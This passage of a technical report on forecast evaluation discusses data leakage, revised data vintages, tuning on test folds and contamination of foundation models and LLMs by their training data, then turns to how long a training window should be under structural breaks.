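| Scaling, outlier removal and similar steps on all rows | at most 0.005 |
| Choosing variables on all rows, when there are many variables | 0.018 |
| Shuffling rows in datasets that really change over time | 0.023 |
| Choosing among models by their test scores | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | 0.045 |

Scaling the data before splitting it is the textbook example of leakage, but it hardly matters in Roth's datasets. Those are mostly tables of unrelated cases, where the average of the test rows is about the same as the average of the training rows. In an economic series, the later average may be quite different. In the ten-quarter example, the slump in quarter 8 pulls the full-sample average growth rate down to 1.7%. A researcher who subtracts that average from the series and then always forecasts zero gets an RMSFE of 2.47 over quarters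 5 to 10, against 2.73 for an expanding window that uses only past data.

The effect of scaling also depends on the model. Rescaling the predictors does not change the forecasts of an ordinary regression. But if a neural network's inputs are scaled between the lowest and highest values of the full sample, they show how far the economy is from a peak or trough that may be years in the future.

Smoothing is more dangerous because many filters use data from both sides of each date. In the ten-quarter example, a three-quarter average centred on quarter 7 is 0.33% because it includes the slump in quarter 8, while the average of quarters 5 to 7 is 2.33%. A model that forecasts from the centred average therefore uses data from the slump one quarter before it happens.

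The best-known filter of this kind in macroeconomics is the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which divides a series y into a smooth trend τ and a cycle. It chooses the trend that minimises

Σ (y_t − τ_t)² + λ Σ [(τ_{t+1} − τ_t) − (τ_t − τ_{t−1})]²

where the first sum penalises distance from the data and the second penalises changes in the trend's slope. The usual λ for quarterly data is 1,600. Because the slope has to change gradually, the trend in any quarter depends on later quarters as well as earlier ones. *Forecasting on the Accuracy-Timeliness Frontier* (2026) notes that this is infeasible in real time and uses a one-sided version for current quarters. *Structural Gaussian mixture vector autoregressive model* (2020) gives a simple recipe for one. The researcher runs the ordinary filter on data up to date t, keeps only the last value, and repeats this for every t.

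Economists often use such filters to estimate the output gap, the difference between actual output and what the economy can sustain, which helps to forecast inflation. *A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap* (2022) cites Orphanides and van Norden for the finding that plain filters tend to revise their past estimates as new data arrive. The paper re-estimates its own neural-network gap with samples that end at different dates and finds it fairly stable. This is a good check for any constructed predictor, because if its past values change when the sample grows, a test that uses the final values uses information from the future.

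Seasonal adjustment can also leak future information into the test, because statistical agencies estimate the usual pattern for each month partly from later years and then revise the adjusted figures. A researcher can avoid this by adjusting the raw data again at each origin, or by using the adjusted figures that the agency had published by then.

Removing outliers from a training window is fine if the rule uses only data in that window, but removing them from the scored forecasts is a decision made with hindsight and can greatly change the score. In the ten-quarter example, leaving out quarter 8 lowers the rolling window's RMSFE from 2.87 to 1.19. Researchers often have good reasons to leave out the spring of 2020, but the resulting score doesn't measure how well the method would forecast another such quarter.

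Macroeconomic data are most vulnerable to leakage from the future when researchers choose variables. Roth found a gain of 0.018 in datasets with more than one variable for every ten rows. FRED-MD, the St. Louis Fed's database of monthly US series, has 126 variables, so a 20-year window has about one for every two rows. Even if all 126 were independent random noise, the best of them would have a correlation of about 0.18 with the target over 240 months by chance. A researcher who picks that variable using the full sample and then runs an otherwise correct rolling test will find that it seems to forecast quite well, because the selection used data from the test months. To avoid this, the researcher has to repeat the selection within each training window.

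### Revised data

For many economic series, the training window contains revised numbers that a forecaster would not have had at the time, but all the repairs so far assume that it doesn't. BEA's revision of third-quarter 2026 growth from 3.4% to 4.3% was unusually quick but not unusually large. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) cites research by Croushore in which the average size of revisions to US GDP growth is more than one percentage point, at an annual rate. Growth has averaged about 3%.

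A researcher who runs a rolling test on GDP data downloaded today therefore gives the model cleaner data than anyone had at the time. Carriero and colleagues also cite a study by Ghysels and others on forecasting bond returns, in which macroeconomic variables lost much of their predictive power when the researchers replaced revised figures with those available at the time. Revised data can also favour the benchmark. In the two-quarter example of growth forecasts, the "same as last quarter" rule gained from the revised figure. Interest rates, exchange rates and share prices need little revision, so a test on financial data may be nearly free of this problem while the same test on GDP is not.

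The repair is to use data vintages. The St. Louis Fed's ALFRED archive keeps old releases along with the dates between which each figure was current, so a researcher can rebuild the dataset as it stood on any date it covers. Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, sets out the rules in detail, though so far the software has run only on artificial data. Several of them are easy to miss:

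- Each training row should use the figures that were current at that row's own date. Otherwise the model learns from polished inputs and then has to forecast from rough ones.
- Growth rates need both levels from the same vintage. If an agency raises the whole level of a series by 1%, mixing vintages creates a month of growth that never happened.
- The earliest figure in the archive may not be the first one published, because some series entered the archive after years of revisions.
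- The outcome needs a date as well. Ahmed uses both the first release and the figure in force 180 days later.

That last choice also affects training. The first estimate of January employment comes out in early February, so a model can train on it then. If the target is the figure as it stands 180 days later, the January row is not complete until August. For a 12-month forecast, this delay adds to the 12-month gap.

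Vintages also show which months were missing at the time. Statistical agencies publish series with different delays, so some series have data for the latest months and others don't. Forecasters call this a ragged edge. Carriero and colleagues handle it by fitting every model on data up to the month before the forecast origin. They carry the last value forward for series that are one month further behind, and exclude series with longer delays.

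Archives of past data vintages cover a limited period. The first FRED-MD vintage dates from August 1999, so a test on these vintages cannot cover the recessions of the early 1980s or 1990. A researcher can run a longer test on revised data or a shorter one on the data available at the time, and it is better to report both.

### Tuning on the same folds

Even when every number in a test is genuine, information from the future can also leak in through the researcher's choice of settings. A researcher tries a model, looks at its rolling RMSFE, changes a setting and tries again. After enough rounds, the settings suit the particular quarters in the test period, even though the model has never trained on them.

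Li gives an approximate upper limit on the size of this effect. If the scores of N versions each have a standard error of ς, the best of them will look better than it is by up to about ς√(2 ln N). Suppose 100 versions are all exactly as good as the benchmark, so their true relative RMSFE is 1, and chance moves each measured ratio by about 0.05. The best could then show a ratio of around 0.85. Many published improvements over an autoregression are smaller than that. Similar versions of one model tend to have similar scores, which reduces the effect.

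Choosing among models by their test scores was the largest leak in Roth's table, and it raised AUC in 92% of the datasets. So did reporting the best of ten runs that differed only in their random seeds, where the gain is close to pure luck. The part of the gain that comes from luck shrinks with the square root of the number of rows. The typical dataset had about 1,900 rows, so with 300 months of macroeconomic data that part should be larger, perhaps two or three times as large if the same rule holds.

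Tuning also makes other leaks bigger. If only some versions of a model can exploit an overlap between targets, the search will tend to pick those versions. Li adds that short training windows favour simple models, so the version that wins in the early folds may not be the best one for the full sample.

Nested tests tune the model inside each training window, which keeps the test data out of the tuning. But the researcher still sees the outer score and can go back to change the list of predictors or the range of penalties. Li therefore recommends reserving a final stretch of data that plays no part in any choice. In Ahmed's similar protocol, the researcher chooses every setting on an earlier development period and freezes it before running the last rolling test.

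A held-out final period gives a clean test only once, and it has to be short. If a researcher reserves the last ten years of quarterly data, the test has 40 forecasts and only one recession, the two-month one of 2020. Li mentions a method by Dwork and colleagues that allows repeated use of the same held-out data by adding noise to the results the researcher sees. But results from 40 forecasts are already imprecise, which leaves little room for added noise.

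It is also hard to prove that nobody looked at the test data early. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) froze their test protocol on 8 September 2026, 22 minutes before they produced the first forecast file, and logged 15 later departures from it. They acknowledge that the only outside record of the protocol dates from the next day. Depositing the plan with a public registry before running anything would have taken very little effort.

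### Models pretrained on the test years

The repairs above control what data a researcher gives a model during the test, but they do not help if the developers already trained the model on the test years. Developers train time-series foundation models on thousands of series and large language models on a large part of the internet, so a test on 2008 may measure recall of that year's data instead of forecasting ability.

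*fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for foundation models, distinguishes two kinds of overlap between training and test data. If developers trained on the test period itself, the reported accuracy is too high. If they trained only on earlier values of the same series, the model has still been trained on a series that is supposed to be new to it. The benchmark relies on developers to report both kinds, because detecting them from outside is an unsolved problem. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a study by Meyer and others of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 foundation models. It found that only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data, and that an overlap of as little as 0.1% could change the average percentage error by 8 to 29 points.

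Researchers can test whether a language model remembers the outcomes it is supposed to forecast. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) give Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data end in December 2023, a company's name, its ticker and a date, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. The prompt contains no news, and the model may answer "unknown", so the combined probability it assigns to "up" and "down" measures how strongly it recalls the outcome. For 29 July 2020, when Kodak shares rose by about 318% after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999. Across all companies, the measure was well above zero for the years up to the cutoff and almost zero in the year after.

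Gao and colleagues tested whether recall affects forecasts made from news headlines. Before the cutoff, when the model rated a headline one step more favorably, the next-day return was 0.21 percentage points higher on average. This link was stronger for companies and dates that the model recalled well. One standard deviation more recall added 0.067 points, or about a third. In a second test, which forecast companies' investment from earnings-call transcripts, the same increase in recall strengthened the link by 12%. Neither effect was statistically significant after the cutoff. Gao and colleagues take this as confirmation, but the evidence is limited because the period after the cutoff is short and the recall measure barely varies in it. The collapse of recall after the cutoff is more convincing evidence than the loss of significance.

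Simple precautions do not seem to be enough. Gao and colleagues cite work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which models recalled economic figures even when the prompt hid identifying details or told them to respect a historical date. In *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, Izadyar (2026) used GPT-4o to judge whether each of about 175,000 economic data releases was good or bad for a currency. The prompts left out the date, and when asked to guess the year of a release, GPT-4o was right only 5.6% of the time. Izadyar also compared GPT-4o with GPT-3.5, whose training data end two years earlier, and found no significant change in their relative performance in the period that only GPT-4o's data covered. Both checks are sensible, but a two-year comparison has little power to detect a modest leak.

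The more thorough solution is to train a model for each date. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, built twelve language models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and took about 2,000 hours of computing on a graphics processor. The team tested them on some 61,000 company headlines from 2014 to 2024. In the clean test, the previous year's model judged each headline. In the leaky test, the 2024 model judged all of them. A one-standard-deviation increase in the signal was associated with a next-day return 28.3 basis points higher in the clean test and 33.0 higher in the leaky test, so on this measure the leak raised apparent accuracy by about a sixth.

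The paper's headline figure is larger, at 26.4 basis points, but it measures how well the difference between the leaky and clean signals predicts returns once the clean signal is taken into account. Another family of dated models, PIT-4B, gained about a tenth from the leak, and a third family, ChronoGPT, gained nothing, probably because it predicted poorly to begin with. Larger models can store more, so the leak in a commercial system could well be bigger than in any of these.

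MACROCAST applies the same principle to macroeconomic series. Carriero and colleagues first train a small network, with about one million parameters, on roughly ten million artificial series that contain trends, cycles, jumps and spikes. This takes about a day on one graphics processor and uses no real data. Then, at every forecast origin, they fit several standard models to that month's ALFRED vintage, including autoregressions and models in which many series share a few common factors. They train the network further on data simulated from these models and on reshuffled blocks of the vintage itself. That step takes nine minutes, so they can repeat it for all of the roughly 300 monthly origins between August 1999 and December 2024. Chronos-2, a leading foundation model with 120 million parameters, would need far too much computation to retrain in this way.

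Forecasts of 123 series were scored against the figures published about six months after each target month. MACROCAST beat an AR(1), an autoregression with one past value, in about 80% of combinations of series and horizon, but the typical gain was small. The table gives the median RMSFE relative to the AR(1).

| Months ahead | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
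| Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |

Payroll employment was the best case, with a ratio of 0.747 one month ahead. The ratios are averages over 25 years and hide large swings between periods. Chronos-2 may have trained on some of the test years, yet it did no better overall than MACROCAST. It was much better on housing, with a ratio of 0.762 at 12 months against 0.921 for MACROCAST. Carriero and colleagues suggest that Chronos-2's broader training data could partly explain this, but their test cannot show whether that data helped by giving the model more to learn from or by leaking information from the test years.

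They admit that the test departs from a true real-time test in two ways. First, the list of excluded series, and the choice of whether to forecast each series as a level, a change or a growth rate, come from a 2016 article that used the full revised sample. These choices contributed to the Bayesian model's poor forecasts of the federal funds rate, with a ratio of 1.557 one month ahead, and so made a rival look worse. Second, researchers working in 2024 to 2026 wrote the recipes for the artificial series. No real figures enter at that stage, but the people who decided how often an artificial series should jump had lived through 2008 and 2020. The test also leaves out forecasts for January to June 2020, an exclusion no one could have planned in advance.

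### Testing only after the training cutoff

When a model is impractical to retrain, the safest test uses only outcomes from after its training data end. Ebrahim and colleagues tested TimesFM-3 this way. Google released the 330-million-parameter model on 31 August 2026, and its documented training data run to November 2023. They gave each method 240 months of data, up to December 2024, for 101 FRED-MD series and scored its forecasts for the 18 months from January 2025 to June 2026. MASE, their error measure, is the average absolute error divided by that of a naive forecast on the earlier data, so lower is better.

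An automatically chosen ARIMA model, a standard extension of the autoregression, had the lowest average at 0.540, compared with 0.556 for a combination of three classical methods and 0.607 for TimesFM-3. The medians were closer, at 0.411 for the ARIMA model and 0.426 for TimesFM-3, because a few series accounted for much of the gap in the averages. For example, TimesFM-3 extended the 2024 cuts in some short-term interest rates much too far. TimesFM-3 beat only one method by a statistically significant margin, the one that repeats the value from a year earlier.

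This rules out memorised outcomes, but not the other leaks. All the data came from the August 2026 vintage, so every method started from 2024 figures that later revisions had improved. The model may also have trained on earlier values of the same series. Since all the forecasts come from a single origin, the same events affect all 101 series, which provide much less independent evidence than 101 unrelated series would.

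The period is too short to say much about how the model behaves in different conditions. It includes the 2026 rise in energy prices, but NBER has not dated a recession since the one that ended in April 2020. Even starting in December 2023, right after the documented training data, would have given the researchers 31 months, enough for two 12-month forecasts that do not overlap. Two of the other foundation models in the comparison came out during the test period, and limiting the test to outcomes from November 2025 onwards leaves eight months. In those months the ARIMA model was still first, with 0.722, and TimesFM-3 had 0.857, ahead only of the naive methods.

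Waiting for new outcomes helps, but developers keep releasing models with later training data, and each one requires another wait. *fev-bench* discusses two ways to organise such tests. In one, researchers submit forecasts before the outcomes exist and wait months for the results. In the other, an organiser keeps the test data secret, as in forecasting competitions. This is faster, but researchers cannot see where their model failed. Dated models like MACROCAST avoid the wait and can cover the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09. But their scores apply only to models small enough to retrain, so a forecaster who wants to use TimesFM-3 or a commercial language model in the next recession has no leak-free test of it from the last one.

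## How long the training window should be

Even in a rolling test without leaks, the researcher has to choose the length of the training window, as does anyone making a real forecast. Older data make a model's coefficients less noisy, but they may come from a time when the economy behaved differently. Schnaubelt's approximation for an autoregression included the errors from both noisy coefficients and outdated data. For the simplest forecasting model, the mean of past values, both errors can be calculated exactly.

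### A mean that shifts once

Suppose a series varies randomly around a mean with noise variance s², and the mean shifted by d exactly m observations ago. The forecaster predicts the next value with the average of the last n observations, where n is at least m. Of these, n − m date from before the shift, so on average the forecast misses the new mean by d(n − m)/n. The average also has a variance of s²/n because it rests on n noisy observations. The expected squared error is

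s² + d²(n − m)²/n² + s²/n

The first term is the noise in the next value, which no forecaster can avoid. The second is the error from using old data, and the third is the error from having little data.

The table shows the sum of the second and third terms for s = 1. If quarterly growth has unpredictable swings with a standard deviation of 2 points, a shift of d = 0.25 changes average growth by half a point.

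| Quarters in the window | Small shift (d = 0.25), 20 quarters ago | Small shift, 8 quarters ago | Large shift (d = 1), 20 quarters ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.073 | 0.050 |
| 25 | 0.043 | 0.069 | 0.080 |
| 33 | 0.040 | 0.066 | 0.185 |
| 50 | 0.043 | 0.064 | 0.380 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.063 | 0.650 |
| 200 | 0.056 | 0.063 | 0.815 |

When the small shift happened 20 quarters ago, using only the data since then adds 0.050 to the expected squared error. A 33-quarter window, which includes 13 quarters from before the shift, adds 0.040, and a 100-quarter window adds 0.050.

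To find the best window in general, let λ be the share of the window that dates from before the shift. The added error is then d²λ² + s²(1 − λ)/m, which is smallest at

λ* = s²/(2md²)

In the first column, the best share of old data, λ*, is 0.4, so the best window has 20/0.6, or about 33, quarters. Including old data beats using only the new data as long as the old share is below 2λ*, or 0.8. A window of 100 quarters reaches that share and breaks even.

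If λ* is 1 or more, the best window is the whole history. For the small shift, this holds for the first eight quarters after the shift. A forecaster who used only those eight quarters would add 0.125 to the expected squared error, about twice as much as one who ignored the shift and used the whole history. For the large shift, λ* is 0.025, so old data are almost no use, and including even five quarters from before the shift raises the added error from 0.050 to 0.080.

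Finding the best window helps only a little in this example. It lowers the total expected squared error from 1.05 to 1.04, which reduces the RMSFE by about half a percent. The choice matters more for models with many coefficients, because limited data adds roughly k·s²/n to the expected squared error of a model with k coefficients.

The mean may also drift instead of jumping. If it moves by a random step with standard deviation q each quarter, the added error is q²n/3 + s²/n, and the best window is √3·s/q quarters long. With q = 0.05 and s = 1, that is about 35 quarters.

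### When the old data are noisier

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, proved that including some data from before the most recent break can be better than estimating a model only on data from after it, which used to be the standard advice. Their proof covers regressions with any number of predictors. They showed that the best share of pre-break data is higher if the break is small, if little time has passed since it, and if the noise increased at the break.

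The last condition matters for US data because many series became calmer in the mid-1980s. Let ψ be the proportional excess of the old noise variance over the new one. The best share becomes

λ* = (1 − ψ)/(2(md²/s² − ψ))

where s² is now the variance after the break. In the worked example with the shift 20 quarters ago, an old variance half as large as the new one (ψ = −0.5) raises the best share from 0.40 to 0.43. If the old variance was twice as large (ψ = 1), the best share is zero. A forecaster in 1990 therefore had less reason to use data from the 1970s than the size of the change in the mean alone would suggest.

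The proof assumes that the predictors are unrelated to the noise at every date, which is false for an autoregression. The direction of the change also matters for an autoregression, because least squares tends to underestimate the coefficient in small samples, as Hännikäinen (2016) notes in *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions*. If the true coefficient has fallen, the older data push the estimate up and partly cancel this error. If it has risen, they push the estimate down and add to the error.

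### What a window contains

In the formula, the window's length and the date of the shift determine how many old observations the window holds. In practice, windows of the same length can cover very different economic conditions. The ten years ending in December 2010 include 26 months of US recession, while the ten years ending in December 2019 include none, because the 2007–09 recession ended in June 2009 and the next one began after the February 2020 peak.

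A model fitted on the later window has no data on how employment, credit and output behave together in a recession, so its coefficients describe only an expansion. A five-year window would have contained no recession months at any monthly forecast origin from June 2014 to February 2020. An expanding window that began in December 1982 would still have included 34 recession months by the end of 2019, but they would have made up less than 8% of the data.

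A rolling test with a fixed ten-year window therefore does not test one unchanging model. The researcher re-estimates the same equation on whatever mix of conditions the last ten years happened to bring. (How the mix of conditions in the test period affects the score is a separate question.)

### Choosing the length by cross-validation

Forecasters do not know d or m, so they cannot use the formula directly. One approach, which Pesaran and Timmermann call the trade-off method, is to estimate the date and size of the break and plug the estimates into the formula. Another is to choose the start date that gave the most accurate past forecasts. The forecaster sets aside the most recent stretch of data, say the last quarter of the sample, and tries each possible start date for the window. For each start date, the forecaster fits the model on the data from that date up to each origin in the recent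 stretch, forecasts the next value and computes the MSFE of these forecasts. The forecaster then uses the start date with the lowest MSFE for the real forecast.

In a rolling test, this choice belongs inside each training window, like any other tuning.

Pesaran and Timmermann point out that ranking windows over a long recent stretch favours those that did well some time ago, while a short stretch makes the ranking noisy. They also recommend that a window contain at least two to three times as many observations as the model has coefficients.

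Hirano and Wright (2018), in *Analyzing Cross-Validation for Forecasting with Structural Instability*, explain where the noise comes from. Each window's squared error has the same three parts as in Lusompa's argument about k-fold. The first comes from the unpredictable part of the outcome, and it is the same for every window if the forecaster scores them all on the same dates. If the dates differ, this part differs too, and the difference swamps the other two parts. The second is the squared gap between the window's forecast and the best possible one, which is what the forecaster wants to compare. The third, the cross term, is pure chance here because every window trains only on earlier data. But when the break is too small to detect reliably, the cross term stays about as large as the squared gap even in very long samples.

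In the worked example, the 33-quarter window's expected squared error is 0.010 lower than the 20-quarter window's. Over 25 forecasts, the chance term alone gives the measured gap a standard deviation of about 0.07. If every forecast faced the same situation, it would take more than 4,000 of them to shrink that standard deviation to half the true gap.

Hirano and Wright propose a less jumpy version called Laplace cross-validation. It takes a weighted average of all possible start dates, with weights that fall exponentially as the squared errors rise, instead of picking the start date with the lowest score. They also test a 2017 method by Inoue, Jin and Rossi. That method uses cross-validation to pick a preliminary window, fits a trend line to the coefficients within it to estimate their current values, and then chooses the window whose coefficients come closest to those values.

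The table shows some of their simulations with 100 observations, where the forecast is the window's mean. Each figure is the added squared error multiplied by 100, so using all the data scores 1 if nothing changes. The breaks have d = 1, and the drift has the same steps of 0.05 as the earlier example. The first row comes from Hirano and Wright's formulas, and the other rows are simulated.

| Method | No change | Break after 25 observations | Break after 75 observations | Drift |
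|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the data | 1.0 | 7.3 | 57.3 | 9.3 |
| Data since the estimated break | 5.4 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| Cross-validation | 4.4 | 5.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| Laplace cross-validation | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16.7 | 6.1 |
| Inoue, Jin and Rossi | 3.1 | 3.2 | 9.1 | 6.0 |

Ordinary cross-validation is a reasonable precaution because it limits the damage from a large recent break. If nothing has changed, however, its added error is more than four times that of using all the data. The Laplace version adds much less error in that case, because averaging moves the start date towards the middle of the range. This shift also makes it the worst of the four selection methods when the break is recent.

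In real data, alternatives to training on all the data rarely improved forecasts. Hirano and Wright fitted an autoregression with one past value to 210 quarterly US series from 1959 to 2017 and forecast one quarter ahead. The table gives the RMSFE relative to using all the data.

| Method | Average | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data since the estimated break | 1.037 | 1.007 | 1.032 | 1.057 |
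| Cross-validation | 1.017 | 1.006 | 1.021 | 1.041 |
| Laplace cross-validation | 0.995 | 0.992 | 1.004 | 1.009 |
| Inoue, Jin and Rossi | 1.003 | 0.995 | 1.011 | 1.020 |

Ordinary cross-validation did worse than the full history for more than three-quarters of the series, since even its 25th percentile is above 1. These are simple models with two coefficients, for which an occasional break does little harm to forecasts from the full history. The researchers also forecast inflation from unemployment, a relation that economists widely believe has weakened. Four quarters ahead, Laplace cross-validation had an RMSFE of 1.41 points for the price index of consumer spending, compared with 1.54 for ordinary cross-validation.

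### Averaging over windows

A forecaster can also avoid choosing a single window length by making a forecast with every length and averaging the results. Recent observations appear in all the windows and old ones only in the long ones, so averaging gives more weight to recent data without discarding the old data.

In the worked example with a small shift 20 quarters ago, averaging the forecasts from all windows of 10 to 100 quarters adds 0.034 to the expected squared error. The best single window adds 0.040, and finding it requires knowing the date and size of the shift. But if the mean never shifted, averaging adds 0.017, compared with 0.010 for using all 100 quarters. If the shift was large (d = 1), averaging adds 0.297, about six times as much as using only the new data.

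Pesaran and Timmermann found the same pattern in simulations. They generated 100 observations of a series that depends on its own previous value and on one other predictor, with a break after observation 75. They repeated this 5,000 times for each type of break. The table shows the MSFE relative to that of an expanding window.

| Method | No break | Predictor's coefficient rises from 1 to 1.5 | Predictor's coefficient rises from 1 to 2 | Only the noise rises, fourfold |
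|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data since the estimated break | 1.017 | 0.863 | 0.400 | 1.207 |
| Trade-off method | 1.017 | 0.876 | 0.429 | 1.191 |
| Cross-validation | 1.032 | 0.828 | 0.559 | 1.030 |
| Average over windows | 1.030 | 0.791 | 0.563 | 1.038 |

Averaging is best when the break is small. When the break is large, a statistical test can date it fairly accurately, and using only the data after it is clearly better. The two methods that look for a break do worst when only the noise changes, because they sometimes discard data that are still useful.

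The trade-off method was based on the finding that pre-break data can improve forecasts, but it generally did slightly worse than using only post-break data. Even when the researchers gave both methods the true break date, the trade-off method's relative MSFE for the small break was 0.767, against 0.750 for post-break data alone. The method needs an estimate of the break's size, and that estimate is poor after 25 observations. The theoretical result is correct, but errors in estimating the break usually outweigh the gain from using pre-break data.

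### Just after a break

In the worked example, the whole history is the best window for the first eight quarters after a small shift. Hännikäinen tested whether something similar holds with realistic data revisions. He simulated autoregressions whose coefficients or noise change at the end of the sample and forecast the next ten quarters. The expanding window was the most accurate method in 52 of 108 combinations of break type, sample size and data treatment when the revisions added new information, and in 55 when they only corrected measurement errors. It did poorly only when the autoregressive coefficient changed by 0.5, which he considers unlikely in practice.

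He then turned to two real episodes, using data as published at the time. For US inflation from the second quarter of 1982 to the third quarter of 1984, the alternatives had RMSFEs 7.5% to 52.9% higher than the expanding window, and a 20-quarter rolling window was the worst. For GDP growth from late 2008 to early 2011, the 20-quarter window was 3% to 21% worse than the expanding window, depending on how he treated revisions. Averaging over windows did about as well as the expanding window in some versions.

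The gap was large in the 1980s probably because a 20-quarter window ending in early 1982 contained only the high inflation of the late 1970s, while an expanding window also included the 1960s. Inflation was lower in the 1960s, and that decade was a better guide to inflation after 1982 than the 1970s were.

The evidence is limited because each episode has only ten forecasts and Hännikäinen chose the starting dates by looking for observations that differed sharply from earlier ones. He also ran a formal break test, which dated the change in GDP growth to early 2006, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2001 to 2014, so a forecaster in 2008 could not have relied much on a break date.

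The expanding window's advantage also fades with time. When he extended the simulations to 20 quarters after the break, averaging over windows and gradually giving less weight to older data beat the expanding window in most cases. For inflation, a 20-quarter rolling window was 9% to 19% worse than the expanding window over the five years from 1982, compared with 46% to 53% worse over the first two and a half years. The advantage also depends on the model. When he forecast the change in inflation instead of its level, several alternatives matched or beat the expanding window on revised figures. A model of changes adapts to a new level by itself, so the old level in the training data does less harm.

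Giannellis, Hall and colleagues (2025) see more promise in rolling windows, at least since 2020. In *Policymaking in Periods of Structural Changes and Structural Breaks*, they point out that early studies found rolling windows useful, but mostly on non-stationary data from before 2000. Later studies, on stationary data from the mid-1990s to 2020, could not confirm the finding. Giannellis and colleagues suggest that this later period had little instability for a rolling window to exploit. The shocks of the early 2020s made series such as inflation non-stationary again, so they write that rolling windows "may again be a sensible way forward".

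This is a reasonable conjecture, and it does not contradict Hännikäinen. The worked example predicts that short windows pay when the shift is large and enough time has passed since it, and that long ones pay just after a shift or when it is small. It is harder to say which case the 2020s belong to. If the inflation surge of 2021–23 was a temporary episode, a five-year window ending in 2025 would have given it far too much weight, as the windows of 1982 did with the late 1970s. (How to treat the pandemic months is a question of its own.)

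Varying the window's length may not help much either. In simulations, Hall, Tavlas and colleagues (2024), in *Inflation forecasting with rolling windows*, found that popular methods for varying it have little advantage over a fixed length as long as inflation stays stationary or stays non-stationary. That finding doesn't cover the case Giannellis and colleagues describe, in which inflation switches from one to the other.

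### Windows that adapt

Machine-learning researchers have developed methods that lengthen the window in calm periods and shorten it after a change, without assuming a particular kind of break. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, start with the slightly different problem of estimating a model's current expected error from its past errors, which requires deciding how far back to average.

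1. For each look-back length k, average the last k losses (such as squared errors) and compute a margin for noise, which shrinks as k grows.
2. Compare this average with the averages over all shorter look-backs. If two averages differ by more than the sum of their margins, count the excess as a sign of change. The largest excess is the estimated cost of old data for length k.
3. Choose the length with the smallest sum of noise margin and estimated cost.

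Suppose the last 10 losses average 2.0 with a margin of 0.6, and the last 40 average 3.5 with a margin of 0.3. The gap of 1.5 exceeds the combined margin of 0.9 by 0.6. The total for 40 is its margin plus this excess, 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. The total for 10 is 0.6, so the algorithm chooses 10. If the last 40 had averaged 2.5, the gap would be within the combined margin and the algorithm would choose 40.

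Han and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the resulting error is at most three times the smallest sum of true change and noise margin that any look-back window could achieve. If the expected loss drifts by at most Δ per period, the best window length is proportional to Δ^(−2/3), so the window should be four times as long when the drift is one-eighth as fast.

The guarantee is hard to use on macroeconomic data. The noise margin includes a term that depends on the largest possible loss. With 40 quarterly losses and a guarantee that holds 90% of the time, this term alone is more than half of the largest possible loss, even for the longest look-back. The sum of two margins then exceeds any possible gap, so the algorithm would never detect a change. Users can lower the constant, but then the proof no longer applies. The method suits settings with many observations per period, such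 as daily returns on many shares.

Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, apply it to such a setting and extend it to the choice of training window. They prove that a model's error is bounded by the sum of three parts: how poorly the model type can describe the current relation, how noisy its estimates are, and the largest change in the data within the training window. A flexible model can describe the relation better, but it needs a longer window to reduce the noise, and a longer window exposes it to more change. In one example, where the relation drifts by η per period, the best window is proportional to η^(−1/2) for a linear model and to η^(−3/5) for a flexible one. Ignoring constants, a drift of 0.0001 per period gives a window of 100 periods for the linear model and about 250 for the flexible one.

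The window and the model therefore have to be chosen together. Every month, Capponi and colleagues fit random forests (averages of many decision trees) and three kinds of penalised linear regression on the last 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 months and on all available data. They hold back a fifth of the days in each month to compare the fitted models. Their method, ATOMS, runs a tournament that compares pairs of models by their recent errors on those days, using Han and colleagues' algorithm to set how far back each comparison goes. Comparing pairs helps because a shock that affects both models' errors equally cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

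They forecast returns on 17 US industry portfolios from January 1990 to November 2016 with 129 predictors. Their measure is an out-of-sample R²,

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)²/Σy²

which is zero for a forecaster who always predicts a return of zero and negative for one who does worse than that. The fixed-window rivals choose from the same fitted models but always look back over the same number of months when comparing them. The cross-validation rival uses five folds within the last 36 months.

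| Method | 1990–2016 | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–09 recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMS | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Fixed, 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Fixed, 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| Fixed, all history | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Cross-validation | 0.035 | −0.009 | 0.071 | 0.014 |

ATOMS is best in every column. Over the whole period its R² is 14% higher than that of the best fixed window. The gain is much smaller in this report's usual measure, the RMSFE relative to a forecast of zero, which equals √(1 − R²). That ratio is 0.975 for ATOMS and 0.978 for the all-history rule, a difference of about 0.3%. Small gains can still matter to investors. A portfolio built on the ATOMS forecasts had an average monthly Sharpe ratio (return per unit of risk) of 0.33, against 0.30 for the all-history rule.

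The R² values may be too high for all the methods. Capponi and colleagues assign 15 monthly predictors to every trading day of their month, which would leak later information into the early days of the month unless the values are lagged. Since all the methods use the same predictors, this should affect their ranking less than their R² values.

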